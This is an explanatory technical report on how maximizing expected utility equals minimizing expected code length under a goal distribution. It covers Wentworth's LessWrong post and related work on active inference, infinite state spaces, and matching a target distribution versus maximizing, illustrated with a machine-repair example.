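# Expected utility maximization as description-length minimization and as inference

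## Utility, code length and inference: the concepts needed

Maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world, under a code that gives high-utility states short descriptions. Expected utility is the standard measure of how good a choice is when its results are uncertain. A code, in the information-theory sense, is a rule for writing the state of the world as a string of zeros and ones. The claim in this form comes from *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong by John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021). The proof takes only a few lines, but the result is harder to interpret, partly because several other theories also turn utilities into logarithms of probabilities but use them differently. All these theories draw on the same few concepts from decision theory, information theory and statistics.

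### Expected utility

Suppose someone has to repair a machine, which will end up working, limping or broken, and suppose these states have utilities 2, 1 and 0. A quick patch is certain to leave the machine limping. An overhaul leaves it working with probability 0.6 and broken with probability 0.4. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the states that might follow, with their probabilities as weights:

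E[u] = Σ p(x) u(x), summing over all states x.

Here p is the outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state given what the agent does, according to whoever is modelling the situation. The patch has expected utility 1 and the overhaul has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so the overhaul is the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes picking the action with the highest expected utility as the orthodox normative theory of decision, meaning a theory of how people should choose.

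The probabilities and utilities in the formula can each be interpreted in more than one way. The probabilities may be someone's degrees of belief or objective chances. Philosophers also disagree about what "given the action" means. Evidential decision theorists treat the action as evidence about the world, while causal decision theorists count only what the action brings about. The two views conflict in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box or left it empty according to a forecast of the choice. The claim about description length holds under either view because it requires only some distribution p for each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that contemporary decision theorists typically take utility to measure preference, whereas the classical utilitarians took it to mean pleasure or happiness.

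The zero point and unit of utility are conventions, much as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we replace u with ku + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number, the expected utility of every action changes from E[u] to kE[u] + c, because probabilities add up to one. The ranking of the actions stays the same. With k = 10 and c = 3, for example, the patch scores 13 and the overhaul 15.

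The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities affect which choice is best, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while going without has utility 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, which averages to 4, so one should take the umbrella. If the utilities 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but going without now averages 4.4 against 4 for the umbrella, so one should go without. Only replacing a utility function u with ku + c, where k > 0, preserves the ranking of choices in every problem. Changes of this form are also enough to turn any utility function on a finite set of states into the logarithm of a probability distribution.

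### Code length

Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two bits per symbol are enough to encode any four symbols, but a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses fewer bits on average for this source. It is a prefix code, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split the string 010110 into A, B and C without commas. Its average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

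In a prefix code, no codeword can begin with another codeword, which limits how many short ones there can be. If A has the codeword 0, for example, no other codeword can begin with 0, which rules out half of all strings. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x cannot exceed one, where L(x) is the length of the codeword for x. The numbers 2^(−L(x)) therefore behave like probabilities. For every distribution P there is a prefix code that describes x in −log P(x) bits, rounded up (logarithms here are to base 2), and every prefix code defines a distribution, though its total may fall short of one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the tutorial's most important observation. Encoding a long sequence as a single block loses at most one bit in total to rounding, so theorists ignore the rounding and allow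 fractional lengths. A state with probability 1/1000 then has a code length of about 9.97 bits, even if no one constructs the code.

Three quantities follow from this. The entropy of p is the average code length when the code suits the source that produces the symbols:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Cross-entropy is the average length when the symbols come from p but the code suits some other distribution g:

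−Σ p(x) log g(x).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between the two, the number of extra bits per symbol that come from using the wrong code:

KL(p‖g) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/g(x)].

The table applies the four-symbol code above, which suits g = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8), to different sources.

| Source p | Entropy of p | Cross-entropy | KL(p‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as g | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits | 0 |
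| All four symbols equally likely | 2 bits | 2.25 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Always A | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So for a given source, no code has a shorter average length than the one matched to it. But for a given code, a source other than the matching one can have shorter descriptions. Under this code, a source that always emits A needs 1 bit per symbol, while the matching source needs 1.75. KL divergence is also asymmetric. If p always emits A and g is the source that matches this code, KL(p‖g) is 1 bit, but KL(g‖p) is infinite because a code for p has no codeword for B, whose length therefore counts as infinite.

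### Fixed data or a fixed model

"Minimum description length" already had a meaning in statistics. Jorma Rissanen introduced the term in 1978 for a principle of learning from data, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize it as the idea that the best explanation of a given set of data is the shortest description of that data. In the oldest version the description has two parts. One chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes

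L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number it takes to state the data D with the hypothesis in hand.

One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Under the hypothesis of a fair coin, each symbol takes one bit to encode, for a total of 10,000 bits. Under the hypothesis that a 1 has probability 1/5, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32, for a total of about 7,220. Stating how many 1s there are, out of 10,001 possible counts, adds about 13 bits, so the second hypothesis still gives a much shorter total. A hypothesis that spelled out the whole sequence would reduce L(D|H) to zero but take about 10,000 bits to state. This is how the principle guards against overfitting, the error of mistaking accidents in the data for regularities. Rissanen and others later replaced the two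 parts with a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, because L(H) depended too much on how one chose to write hypotheses down. In every version, the data are fixed and the statistician looks for a model.

In the claim about utility, the model stays fixed and the agent changes the world. If the code gives a working machine a short description, a repairer shortens the expected description by fixing the machine. In a review beneath johnswentworth's post, Leon Lang compares this to generative modelling in reverse. Machine learning usually adjusts a model to match the distribution of the data, whereas here the agent adjusts the distribution of the world to match the model. Rissanen's principle also applies to data already observed, while the agent averages over states that may not occur. Finally, the claim has no counterpart to L(H), so a complicated goal carries no penalty.

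The code must stay fixed. As Grünwald points out, once a sequence is known, one can always design a code that writes it as a single 1. A repairer allowed to change the code could therefore give the broken machine a one-bit description without repairing it.

The fixed model is the goal distribution, g. For a utility function u on a finite set of states,

g(x) = exp(βu(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(βu(x)).

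States with higher utility get higher probability. The normalizer Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive scale β converts units of utility into units of log-probability; physicists call it inverse temperature. The claim about description length holds for any positive β, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change any choices, but in some of the related theories the value of β affects behaviour. In the post, g is called M2 and p is called M1.

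Because g can assign a high probability to the machine working even when everybody expects it to break, g is not a forecast. Similarly, Grünwald stresses that using a code, in general, does not mean assuming that the data come from the corresponding distribution.

### Conditioning and variational inference

Inference concerns what to believe about things one has not observed, given the things one has. In an example from Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, a farmer works out the quality of the soil from the size of the harvest. The farmer needs a joint model P(x, z), which gives a probability to every combination of an observation x and a hidden state z. Bayesian conditioning keeps the part of the model that agrees with the actual observation and rescales it to add up to one:

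P(z|x) = P(x, z) / P(x), with P(x) = Σ P(x, z), summing over z.

Suppose the repairer thinks a bearing is worn with probability 0.2, and that the machine grinds 90% of the time with a worn bearing and 10% of the time with an unworn one. The machine is grinding. The joint probability of a worn bearing and grinding is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and that of an unworn bearing and grinding is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. These add up to 0.26, so the probability that the bearing is worn rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

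With two hidden states the sum is trivial, but with very many it can be out of reach. Variational inference avoids the sum. One picks a trial distribution q over the hidden states, usually from some convenient family, and adjusts it to minimize the variational free energy F(q), which has a bound that fits on one line:

F(q) = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/P(x, z)] = KL(q‖P(z|x)) − log P(x) ≥ −log P(x).

We can compute F(q) from the joint model alone, and the q that minimizes it, out of all possible distributions, is the exact answer that conditioning would give. In the bearing example, the minimum is −log P(x) = 1.94 bits. A trial distribution of half and half gives F = 2.06 bits, and the repairer's opinion from before the grinding, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 2.69 bits. If we search only a convenient family that leaves out the exact answer, minimizing F finds the member with the smallest KL divergence from that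 answer. We will use q only for trial distributions like these.

F(q) also equals the average of −log P(x, z) under q, minus the entropy of q. The first term is an expected code length. Minimizing it alone would put all of q on the most probable hidden state, and the entropy term keeps q spread out. Gottwald and Braun distinguish variational free energy from a second quantity, also called "free energy", that trades off utility against the resources used in deliberation. The two quantities have the same algebraic form but separate motivations.

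### Policies and Markov decision processes

Many decisions are made in sequence. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the environment in which such decisions are made. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. For example, a factory manager might decide every morning whether to run a machine or service it. Running a worn machine earns money today but may break it by tomorrow.

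The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is an instance of maximizing expected utility, where the utility of a history is its total reward. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action in its state and the environment's probabilities for each new state after the action. The decision maker controls only the policy's probabilities. When the decision maker sees only noisy signs of the state, such as a grinding sound, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, and choosing well also requires conditioning on those signs.

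The symbol p0 stands for the default policy, the distribution over actions before any deliberation or training. In some theories a decision maker incurs a penalty for departing from it, and KL divergence measures the departure. If the repairer habitually patches nine machines out of ten and overhauls the tenth, then always patching has a KL divergence of 0.15 bits from the default, and always overhauling has one of 3.32 bits.

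## The identity: expected utility as negative expected code length

### From utility to code length

Suppose the world has finitely many possible states and a utility function u assigns a number to each. The goal distribution for u is g(x) = exp(βu(x))/Z, and a code that suits g describes state x in −log g(x) bits. Putting the formula for g into the logarithm gives

−log g(x) = −log [exp(βu(x))/Z] = log Z − βu(x).

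This step works if exp and log have the same base. This section uses base 2, so exp(y) means 2^y, and each extra unit of utility shortens the description by β bits. With the usual base e, multiplying β by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the same goal distribution.

An agent rarely knows which state will follow an action, so the next step is to average over the outcome distribution p:

Σ p(x) [−log g(x)] = log Z − β Σ p(x) u(x) = log Z − βE[u].

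Averaging leaves log Z unchanged because it is the same for every state. The left-hand side is the cross-entropy, which can be interpreted as an average code length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces this interpretation to Shannon's source coding theorem and applies it to the usual training loss of a classifier, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label using the model's predictions.

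The action affects the right-hand side only through E[u], because Z is a sum over all states with weights that depend on u and β but not on p. If one action's expected utility is d units higher than another's, its expected code length is βd bits shorter. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected code length therefore rank actions the same way, including ties.

The conversion also works in the other direction if we take any distribution g that assigns a positive probability to every state and let u(x) = log g(x). Expected utility is then exactly the negative of expected code length. The four-symbol code from the previous section, with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, corresponds to utilities of −1, −2, −3 and −3 for A, B, C and D. An agent with these utilities is indifferent between C and D, and between B and an even gamble on A or C. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a paper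 from 2025, makes the same conversion and points out that such utilities can never be above zero. This doesn't restrict preferences, because the zero point of utility is a convention. A state with probability zero, which finite utilities never produce, would need a utility of minus infinity, and an action with any chance of leading there would rank below every action with none.

The correspondence is not one to one. Adding a constant c to u multiplies every weight exp(βu(x)), and therefore Z, by exp(βc), so g stays the same. Multiplying u by k has the same effect as multiplying β by k, which changes g. The same preferences therefore have a family of goal distributions, one for each positive β. As johnswentworth notes, raising all the probabilities in g to a positive power and rescaling them to add up to one gives another member of the family.

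### The repair example in bits

With β = 1, the machine's three states have weights 4, 2 and 1, which sum to Z = 7.

| State | Utility | Weight 2^u | g | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Limping | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Broken | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

The patch always leaves the machine limping, so its expected code length is 1.81 bits. The overhaul's expected code length is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 2.81 = 1.61 bits. The formula gives the same results when we subtract the expected utilities, 1 and 1.2, from log 7, which is 2.81. The overhaul's expected utility is 0.2 units higher, and its expected code length is 0.2 bits shorter.

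If the overhaul succeeds with probability q, its expected utility is 2q and its expected code length is 2.81 − 2q. On either measure, it ties with the patch at q = 1/2, where the choice flips.

Other values of β give other codes for the same preferences:

| β | g (working, limping, broken) | Patch | Overhaul | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 1.59 bits | 1.57 bits | 0.02 bits |
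| 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 1.81 bits | 1.61 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 2.39 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.40 bits |

The overhaul has a shorter expected code length than the patch at each value of β, by a margin proportional to β. The patch's expected code length is 1.59, 1.81 or 2.39 bits depending on β, although the machine and the repairer are the same in each case. So a statement like "this action leaves the world at 1.81 bits" means little without the value of β, and even the size of the overhaul's advantage depends on the choice of units.

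The equivalence holds for ideal code lengths, which can be fractions, but it can fail for real codewords, whose lengths are whole numbers. Suppose "working" is written as 0, "limping" as 10 and "broken" as 110. Each codeword is 0.19 bits longer than the ideal, so the code still ranks the actions correctly. But an engineer compressing a long list of machine reports would shorten 110 to 11, since no other codeword begins with 11. "Limping" and "broken" would then both take two bits. A repairer who minimized expected codeword length would prefer an overhaul with only a 10% chance of success (1.9 bits) to the patch (2 bits), although the overhaul's expected utility is 0.2 and the patch's is 1.

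A large β mostly avoids this problem. Rounding the ideal lengths up to whole numbers adds less than one bit per state, or less than 1/β units of utility. With β = 100, the whole-number code can misrank two actions only if their expected utilities differ by less than 0.01.

### Earlier and later versions

Ortega and Braun published the algebra in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), twelve years before johnswentworth's post. Others had already drawn parallels between utility and information. *An information theory for preferences* (2003) treats utility functions like probability densities and measures the KL divergence between them, but without exponentials. Ortega and Braun also cite work on structural similarities between entropy and utility, and then-recent proposals in control theory to use relative entropy as a measure of utility.

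In their Theorem 2, each state x has a desirability d(x). For every positive α, there is a probability distribution whose logarithm is αd(x) plus the constant −ln Σ exp(αd(x)). This is the goal distribution, with α as the scale and the constant as −log Z. The theorem needs an extra condition when there are infinitely many states. Ortega and Braun call the logarithm of a probability a "reward", a definition they derive from three axioms.

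Their Theorem 3 expresses expected reward as a negative cross-entropy. An agent and an environment take turns producing actions and observations. The agent has a distribution P over whole histories, which combines its action probabilities with its predictions of what it will observe. The actual histories follow a distribution G, which combines the same action probabilities with the environment's real observation probabilities. The agent's reward for a history is ln P, so its expected reward under G is the negative cross-entropy between G and P. In the notation used here, G is the outcome distribution p, and P takes the place of g.

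In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far, starting at one half. Its code uses 1 bit for the first toss. As the estimate approaches 0.9, the average code length falls towards its minimum, the entropy of the coin, which is about 0.47 bits per toss. This agent improves its score by changing the code to fit the coin, which the repairer is not allowed to do. Ortega and Braun's results give the identity for a fixed utility function if one converts the utilities with Theorem 2 and averages the result as in Theorem 3. Both steps are in the 2009 paper, but they are presented in terms of information content and surprise rather than codes. The description-length interpretation and its use as a definition of optimization come from johnswentworth.

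A sequel, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), states the same relation in the form U = α log P + β. In that paper, α is now a temperature, the inverse of the scale this report calls β, and β is now an additive constant.

johnswentworth ends the post by guessing that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said all this. As far as the formula goes, the guess was right. Friston is the main proponent of active inference, a theory in which agents act so as to make their observations fit their prior beliefs. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, identify value with log-evidence, or negative surprise, and replace cost functions with prior beliefs about the states an agent will occupy. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, from 2013, defines the utility of a final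 state as the logarithm of its prior probability. *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, from 2014, starts with the returns from each outcome and converts them into prior beliefs with a softmax function and a scale β, which is the formula for g. However, active inference usually adds other terms to the score. The 2013 paper, for instance, also rewards a policy for keeping the final state uncertain, so its agents need not maximize expected utility.

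*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) places the identity in a more general theory. It describes a decision problem by three components: the probabilities of whole histories, the return from each history, and a rule for combining the returns under uncertainty, such as taking the average. A "duality" keeps one component fixed and exchanges the roles of the other two. The identity is a case of "object duality", which keeps the averaging rule and exchanges the roles of probabilities and returns. Rosas and colleagues credit the identity to a 2016 paper by Pedro Ortega and Naftali Tishby and to johnswentworth's post. Because their version covers whole histories, it applies directly to a series of decisions. If the return is a sum of rewards, each reward r shortens the description of the history by βr bits.

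They also turn utilities into probabilities more simply, by dividing non-negative utilities by their total. In the repair example this gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Expected utility is three times the average of these numbers under p, so maximizing that average gives the same choices as maximizing expected utility. But the numbers depend on where one puts the zero of utility. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences but would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while g remains 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This version also has no logarithm, so the averages aren't code lengths.

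### Whose probabilities?

The identity holds for any outcome distribution p, so it leaves open where p comes from. johnswentworth's formal statement answers this question in part. Let θ stand for whatever can vary, such as the repairer's choice of action. Each θ has its own outcome distribution, M1(θ), and the code suits a fixed model M2. An optimizer takes a value θ and returns a value θ′ such that

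E[−log P(X|M2)] under M1(θ′) ≤ E[−log P(X|M2)] under M1(θ),

with equality only if θ already achieves the minimum. A process that replaces patches with overhauls satisfies the condition in the repair example, because it reduces the expected length from 1.81 to 1.61 bits. The definition does not require a best choice in a single step, or an identifiable part of the world that does the choosing. θ could be a physical quantity that changes over time, provided that the expected code length keeps falling until it reaches the minimum.

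In reply to the commenter Jeffrey Ladish, johnswentworth explains that M1 belongs to an observer who describes the process, and M2 describes what the process is steering towards. Neither is the optimizer's own model of the world. So two observers can disagree about whether something is optimizing. Suppose the repairer believes that an overhaul works 60% of the time, but an inspector knows that the true figure for this type of machine is 40%. The inspector calculates an expected length of 2.01 bits for the overhaul and concludes that switching from patching to overhauling makes things worse, while the repairer considers the switch an improvement.

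In the same reply, johnswentworth suggests that there is probably a limit to how far a subsystem can reduce the expected length unless its output depends on other variables in the environment. In the repair example, say an overhaul works if the frame is sound, which has a probability of 0.6, and fails if the frame has a crack. A repairer who can't examine the frame does best by overhauling, with an expected length of 1.61 bits. A repairer who examines it first can overhaul the machine if the frame is sound and patch it otherwise, which gives 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 1.81 = 1.21 bits. The value of the inspection is therefore 0.4 bits, which matches the rise in expected utility from 1.2 to 1.6.

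Finally, an observer has to decide how p should depend on the action. johnswentworth's notation allows both main views. For an evidential decision theorist, M1(θ) is a base model conditioned on the fact that the action is θ. For a causal decision theorist, it is the base model after an intervention that sets the action to θ without changing anything upstream of it. For example, suppose repairers tend, without knowing why, to choose overhauls for machines with cracked frames, so that only 30% of the machines that get overhauls have sound frames, compared with 60% of all machines. An intervention doesn't change the frame, so the causal calculation still gives 1.61 bits for the overhaul, which is shorter than the patch's 1.81. If the repairer's choice is evidence about the frame in the same way, the evidential calculation gives 2.81 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.21 bits for the overhaul, so the patch is better.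 The identity holds in both calculations, so it doesn't show which is right.

### Infinitely many states

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a difficulty in the comments on johnswentworth's post. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, its utility function has no upper limit, so for any state there is a better one. But no description can be shorter than zero bits, so every code has a state with the shortest description.

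Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more utility must also be bigger, and so takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it. In his example, optimization might shorten the description of a world with room for ten paperclips from 100 bits to 1, and that of a world with room for 10^100 paperclips from 10^101 bits to 1. The formula gives the same pattern for finite worlds. If there can be at most N paperclips, and each is worth one unit of utility, then with β = 1 the description of a world with n paperclips takes almost exactly N + 1 − n bits. A world with no paperclips therefore takes about 11 bits when N is 10 and about 1,000,001 bits when N is a million, while a world with the maximum number takes about 1 bit in both cases.

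So a code exists for any finite N. But as N grows, the code length of any particular number of paperclips grows without limit, and if N is infinite, no code exists. Another commenter, Sonata Green, explained why in terms of codewords. Each additional paperclip must shorten the codeword by at least one symbol, so if the codeword for no paperclips has ten symbols, there are none left to remove for the eleventh paperclip. Allowing fractional lengths doesn't help, because under the Kraft inequality every state with a code length of ten bits or less contributes at least 1/1024 to a sum that cannot exceed one, so there can be at most 1,024 such states.

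A utility function can lack a goal distribution even when utility is bounded. johnswentworth gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 for every whole number of paperclips. An agent with this utility function is indifferent to everything, but Z is infinite because it is the sum of infinitely many equal positive terms. The goal distribution would have to give every whole number the same probability, which no probability distribution can do.

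When there are infinitely many states, the same argument rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, for example, every term in the sum is at least 1, so the sum is infinite for any β. Kokotajlo had asked whether the post assumed a version of expected utility theory in which utility has upper and lower bounds. Under that assumption, with infinitely many states, the goal distribution would not exist. For Z to be finite, only finitely many states can have utilities above any given level, so utilities must fall without limit as one goes through the states.

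Ortega and Braun's Theorem 2 therefore needs a correction. It allows any countable set of states, such as the whole numbers, and requires only that desirability have an upper bound. A constant desirability of 1 on the whole numbers meets these conditions, but the sum in the theorem is then infinite, so the distribution does not exist. In the proof, Ortega and Braun divide the sum by itself to show that the probabilities add up to one, without checking that the sum is finite. The theorem is correct for finite sets, and for infinite ones if we add the condition that the sum converges. Their 2010 sequel avoids the problem by assuming that all probability spaces are finite.

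Even where the sum can converge, it may do so only for some values of β. Let the states be the positive whole numbers, with u(n) = −log n, so that the agent wants n to be small. The weight of n is then n^(−β), and the sum

1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + 1/4^β + …

is finite only if β is greater than 1. With β = 2 it is about 1.64, and the code length of n is 2 log n + 0.72 bits. This is very close to a code that Grünwald describes for whole numbers of unknown size, which takes 2 log n + 1 bits. With β = 1 we would need a code that takes log n bits plus a constant, and no such code exists. Grünwald explains the reason: log n bits are enough if one knows in advance how large n can be, but otherwise the description also has to tell the reader where it ends.

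These two values of β represent the same preferences, but only one has a code. The claim that every positive β gives a goal distribution is therefore true only for finite sets of states. Some utility functions have no suitable β, even though they fall without limit. For example, u(n) = −log log n, for n above 2, falls so slowly that the sum is infinite for every β.

johnswentworth's solution is to leave the weights exp(βu(x)) as they are, without dividing by Z. Statisticians call a set of weights with an infinite total an improper distribution, and Bayesians sometimes use one as a prior. An improper distribution gives no probability for a single state, but it does give ratios between states: if one state has four times the weight of another, its description is two bits shorter. In general,

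length of x − length of y = β[u(y) − u(x)].

The infinite term log Z appears in both lengths, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. johnswentworth justifies this by cutting the set of states off at N, which makes log Z finite, taking differences, and then letting N grow. Having 7 paperclips rather than 5 saves 2β bits for every N large enough to include both, so it saves 2β bits in the limit.

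Expected code lengths need more care than code lengths for single states. Suppose an action leads to n paperclips with probability 1/2^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expected number is 1, so the action should be β bits better than one that certainly produces none. But a code cut off at N has no codewords for larger numbers, and the action has some chance of exceeding any N, so its expected code length is infinite at every cut-off and the advantage of β bits never appears. One fix is to take the limit for each state separately and average afterwards. Another is to merge all the states from N upwards into a single state, "N or more", with utility N. The difference between the two actions then approaches β bits as N grows.

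johnswentworth compares the method to the way information theory treats continuous quantities. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so one specifies it to some precision. Each halving of the interval adds one bit to the length of every value, which leaves the differences unchanged. Grünwald similarly treats the negative logarithm of a density as the code length at unit precision. The comparison is only partly apt. Once we choose a precision, an ordinary probability density gives a real code that covers every value. For a paperclip maximizer with no upper limit, there are real codes for worlds with up to N paperclips, but none that covers all the states the agent cares about.

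With finitely many states, "number of bits" can be taken literally, because a person could write out a code whose codeword lengths are within one bit of the ideal. Short codewords are scarce, so shortening one state's description means lengthening another's. Relative code lengths are defined as utility differences multiplied by β, so they don't involve this tradeoff, and changing one state's utility has no effect on the other states' code lengths. They rank actions correctly because they are the utilities with the sign reversed and the unit labeled "bits".

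## Does a utility maximizer make the world resemble a target distribution?

Because expected utility and code length are interchangeable, johnswentworth interprets any expected utility maximizer as "trying to make the world look like a particular model", namely the goal distribution g. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the agent can prefer another outcome distribution p to g itself. A repairer who could choose any outcome distribution would make the machine certain to work, whereas g gives a working machine a probability of only 4/7.

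### Entropy plus divergence

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so expected code length splits into two parts:

Σ p(x) [−log g(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖g).

johnswentworth interprets the parts as two objectives: to make the world more predictable, and to make its distribution close to g. (The post's formula has the two distributions inside the KL term in the wrong order, as Leon Lang pointed out. The order matters here, because KL(g‖p) is infinite for both the patch and the overhaul. Each rules out a state to which g gives a positive probability.)

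The patch is certain to leave the machine limping, so its entropy is 0 and its KL divergence from g is 1.81 bits. The overhaul has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a divergence of 0.64 bits, for a lower total of 1.61. A repairer who switches from patching to overhauling to maximize expected utility therefore makes the result less predictable. Entropy and divergence are not really separate objectives, because KL(p‖g) contains −H(p). The entropy cancels in the sum, which then depends on p only through expected utility. Once the utilities are given, the agent has no further preference for predictability.

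### Matching and maximizing

The table compares four outcome distributions for the machine, with β = 1. The last column is the expected code length.

| Outcome distribution | Expected utility | H(p) | KL(p‖g) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Even gamble on working or broken | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Limping for certain | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Exact match to g | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |

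An expected utility maximizer ranks options by the sum. An agent that tried to match g, or a matcher, would rank them by the KL column, which gives a different order. A machine that is certain to work is no closer to g than an even gamble, though its expected utility is twice as high. The gamble has the same expected utility as a machine that is certain to limp, but is one bit closer to g. The exact match has a lower expected utility than certain success because it leaves the machine limping two times in seven and broken one time in seven.

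Expected utility is a weighted average, so it is highest only when all the probability is on the best state or on states tied with it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this point about language models trained by reinforcement learning. The model with the highest expected reward is one that always produces the single highest-scoring text. They add that this would be true even with perfect exploration, or with a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly. To address this, they penalize the model for departing from the original model, which changes the objective.

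A matcher minimizes the divergence from g, which is log Z − βE[u] − H(p), so it values each bit of uncertainty as much as 1/β units of utility. The maximizer prefers the overhaul to the patch only if the overhaul's chance of success is above 0.5, but with β = 1 the matcher prefers it if that chance is above about 0.17. At a chance of 0.2, the overhaul has a lower expected utility than the patch (0.4 against 1), but it diverges less from g (1.69 bits against 1.81).

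*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares the two aims in a simulation. The target distribution has two humps, centred on 1 and 4. The researchers optimized a second distribution, made of two bell curves with adjustable centres and widths, for each aim in turn. Maximizing the expected log-probability under the target, which they call the evidence objective, produced an extremely sharp spike at the target's mode. Minimizing the KL divergence, which they call the divergence objective, reproduced both humps almost exactly.

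They also suggest that a divergence objective could explain probability matching, which psychologists often observe in repeated choices. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of the time, when they could win 90% by always choosing the first. However, if the states are the two options, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, someone who matches the goal distribution would choose them in a nine-to-one ratio only when β is about 4.

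Maximizing expected reward is easily confused with matching a target distribution. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for training image generators with rewards, correctly splits expected reward into a KL term and an entropy term, and notes that maximizing it also pushes entropy down. It then ignores the entropy term and equates maximizing expected reward with minimizing KL divergence. In the repair example, ignoring that term would change the best outcome from a machine that is certain to work to one that works with probability 4/7. A table in the same appendix correctly gives the endpoint of reward maximization as the output with the highest reward.

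Experiments with standard training methods show a similar concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested GRPO, a common algorithm, on a grid where several regions tied for the highest reward. GRPO put most of the probability on one of them, although a distribution proportional to reward would have covered them all. Expected reward is the same whether the probability is concentrated on one tied region or spread over several. Moving from one tied state to an even split between two adds one bit of entropy and removes one bit of divergence, so their sum stays the same. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, found that GRPO also makes the outputs of language models less diverse. For users who want a specified mix of outputs, it replaces the usual reward with rewards based on KL and other divergences.

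An anonymous commenter on johnswentworth's post objected that an agent able to impose any distribution would reduce the entropy to zero, so "it's all about the entropy term". The commenter contrasted this with the bias–variance tradeoff in statistics, where the best solution balances two sources of error. johnswentworth replied that the KL term still determines which state the agent picks, and that he had not meant the split into entropy and KL terms to describe a balance.

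The reply is correct. All three certain outcomes have zero entropy, so only their divergences from g, which are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, distinguish a working machine from a broken one. But the divergence of a certain outcome is the code length of that state, so the KL term here only ranks the states by utility. Any goal distribution in which "working" was the most probable state would lead to the same choice, whatever its proportions.

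### Which distribution counts as a match

The same preferences give a different goal distribution for each β, so a matcher's behaviour depends on β, while a maximizer's does not. With β = 2, an exact match leaves the machine working 76% of the time, for an expected utility of 1.71. With β = 0.1, it leaves the machine working 36% of the time and broken 31% of the time, for an expected utility of 1.05.

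The order of two options can also change:

| β | KL, working for certain | KL, even gamble | Closer to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.49 bits | 0.59 bits | Gamble |
| 1 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | Tie |
| 2 | 0.39 bits | 1.39 bits | Working for certain |

With β = 0.1, a matcher would turn down a guaranteed repair in favour of a coin toss between a working machine and a broken one. A utility maximizer's preferences are compatible with all of the models, so it is hard to say which one it is supposed to be making the world resemble. The disagreement disappears only as β grows without limit, because the goal distribution then concentrates on the best state and, as Millidge and colleagues note, the two objectives become identical.

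### If entropy is fixed

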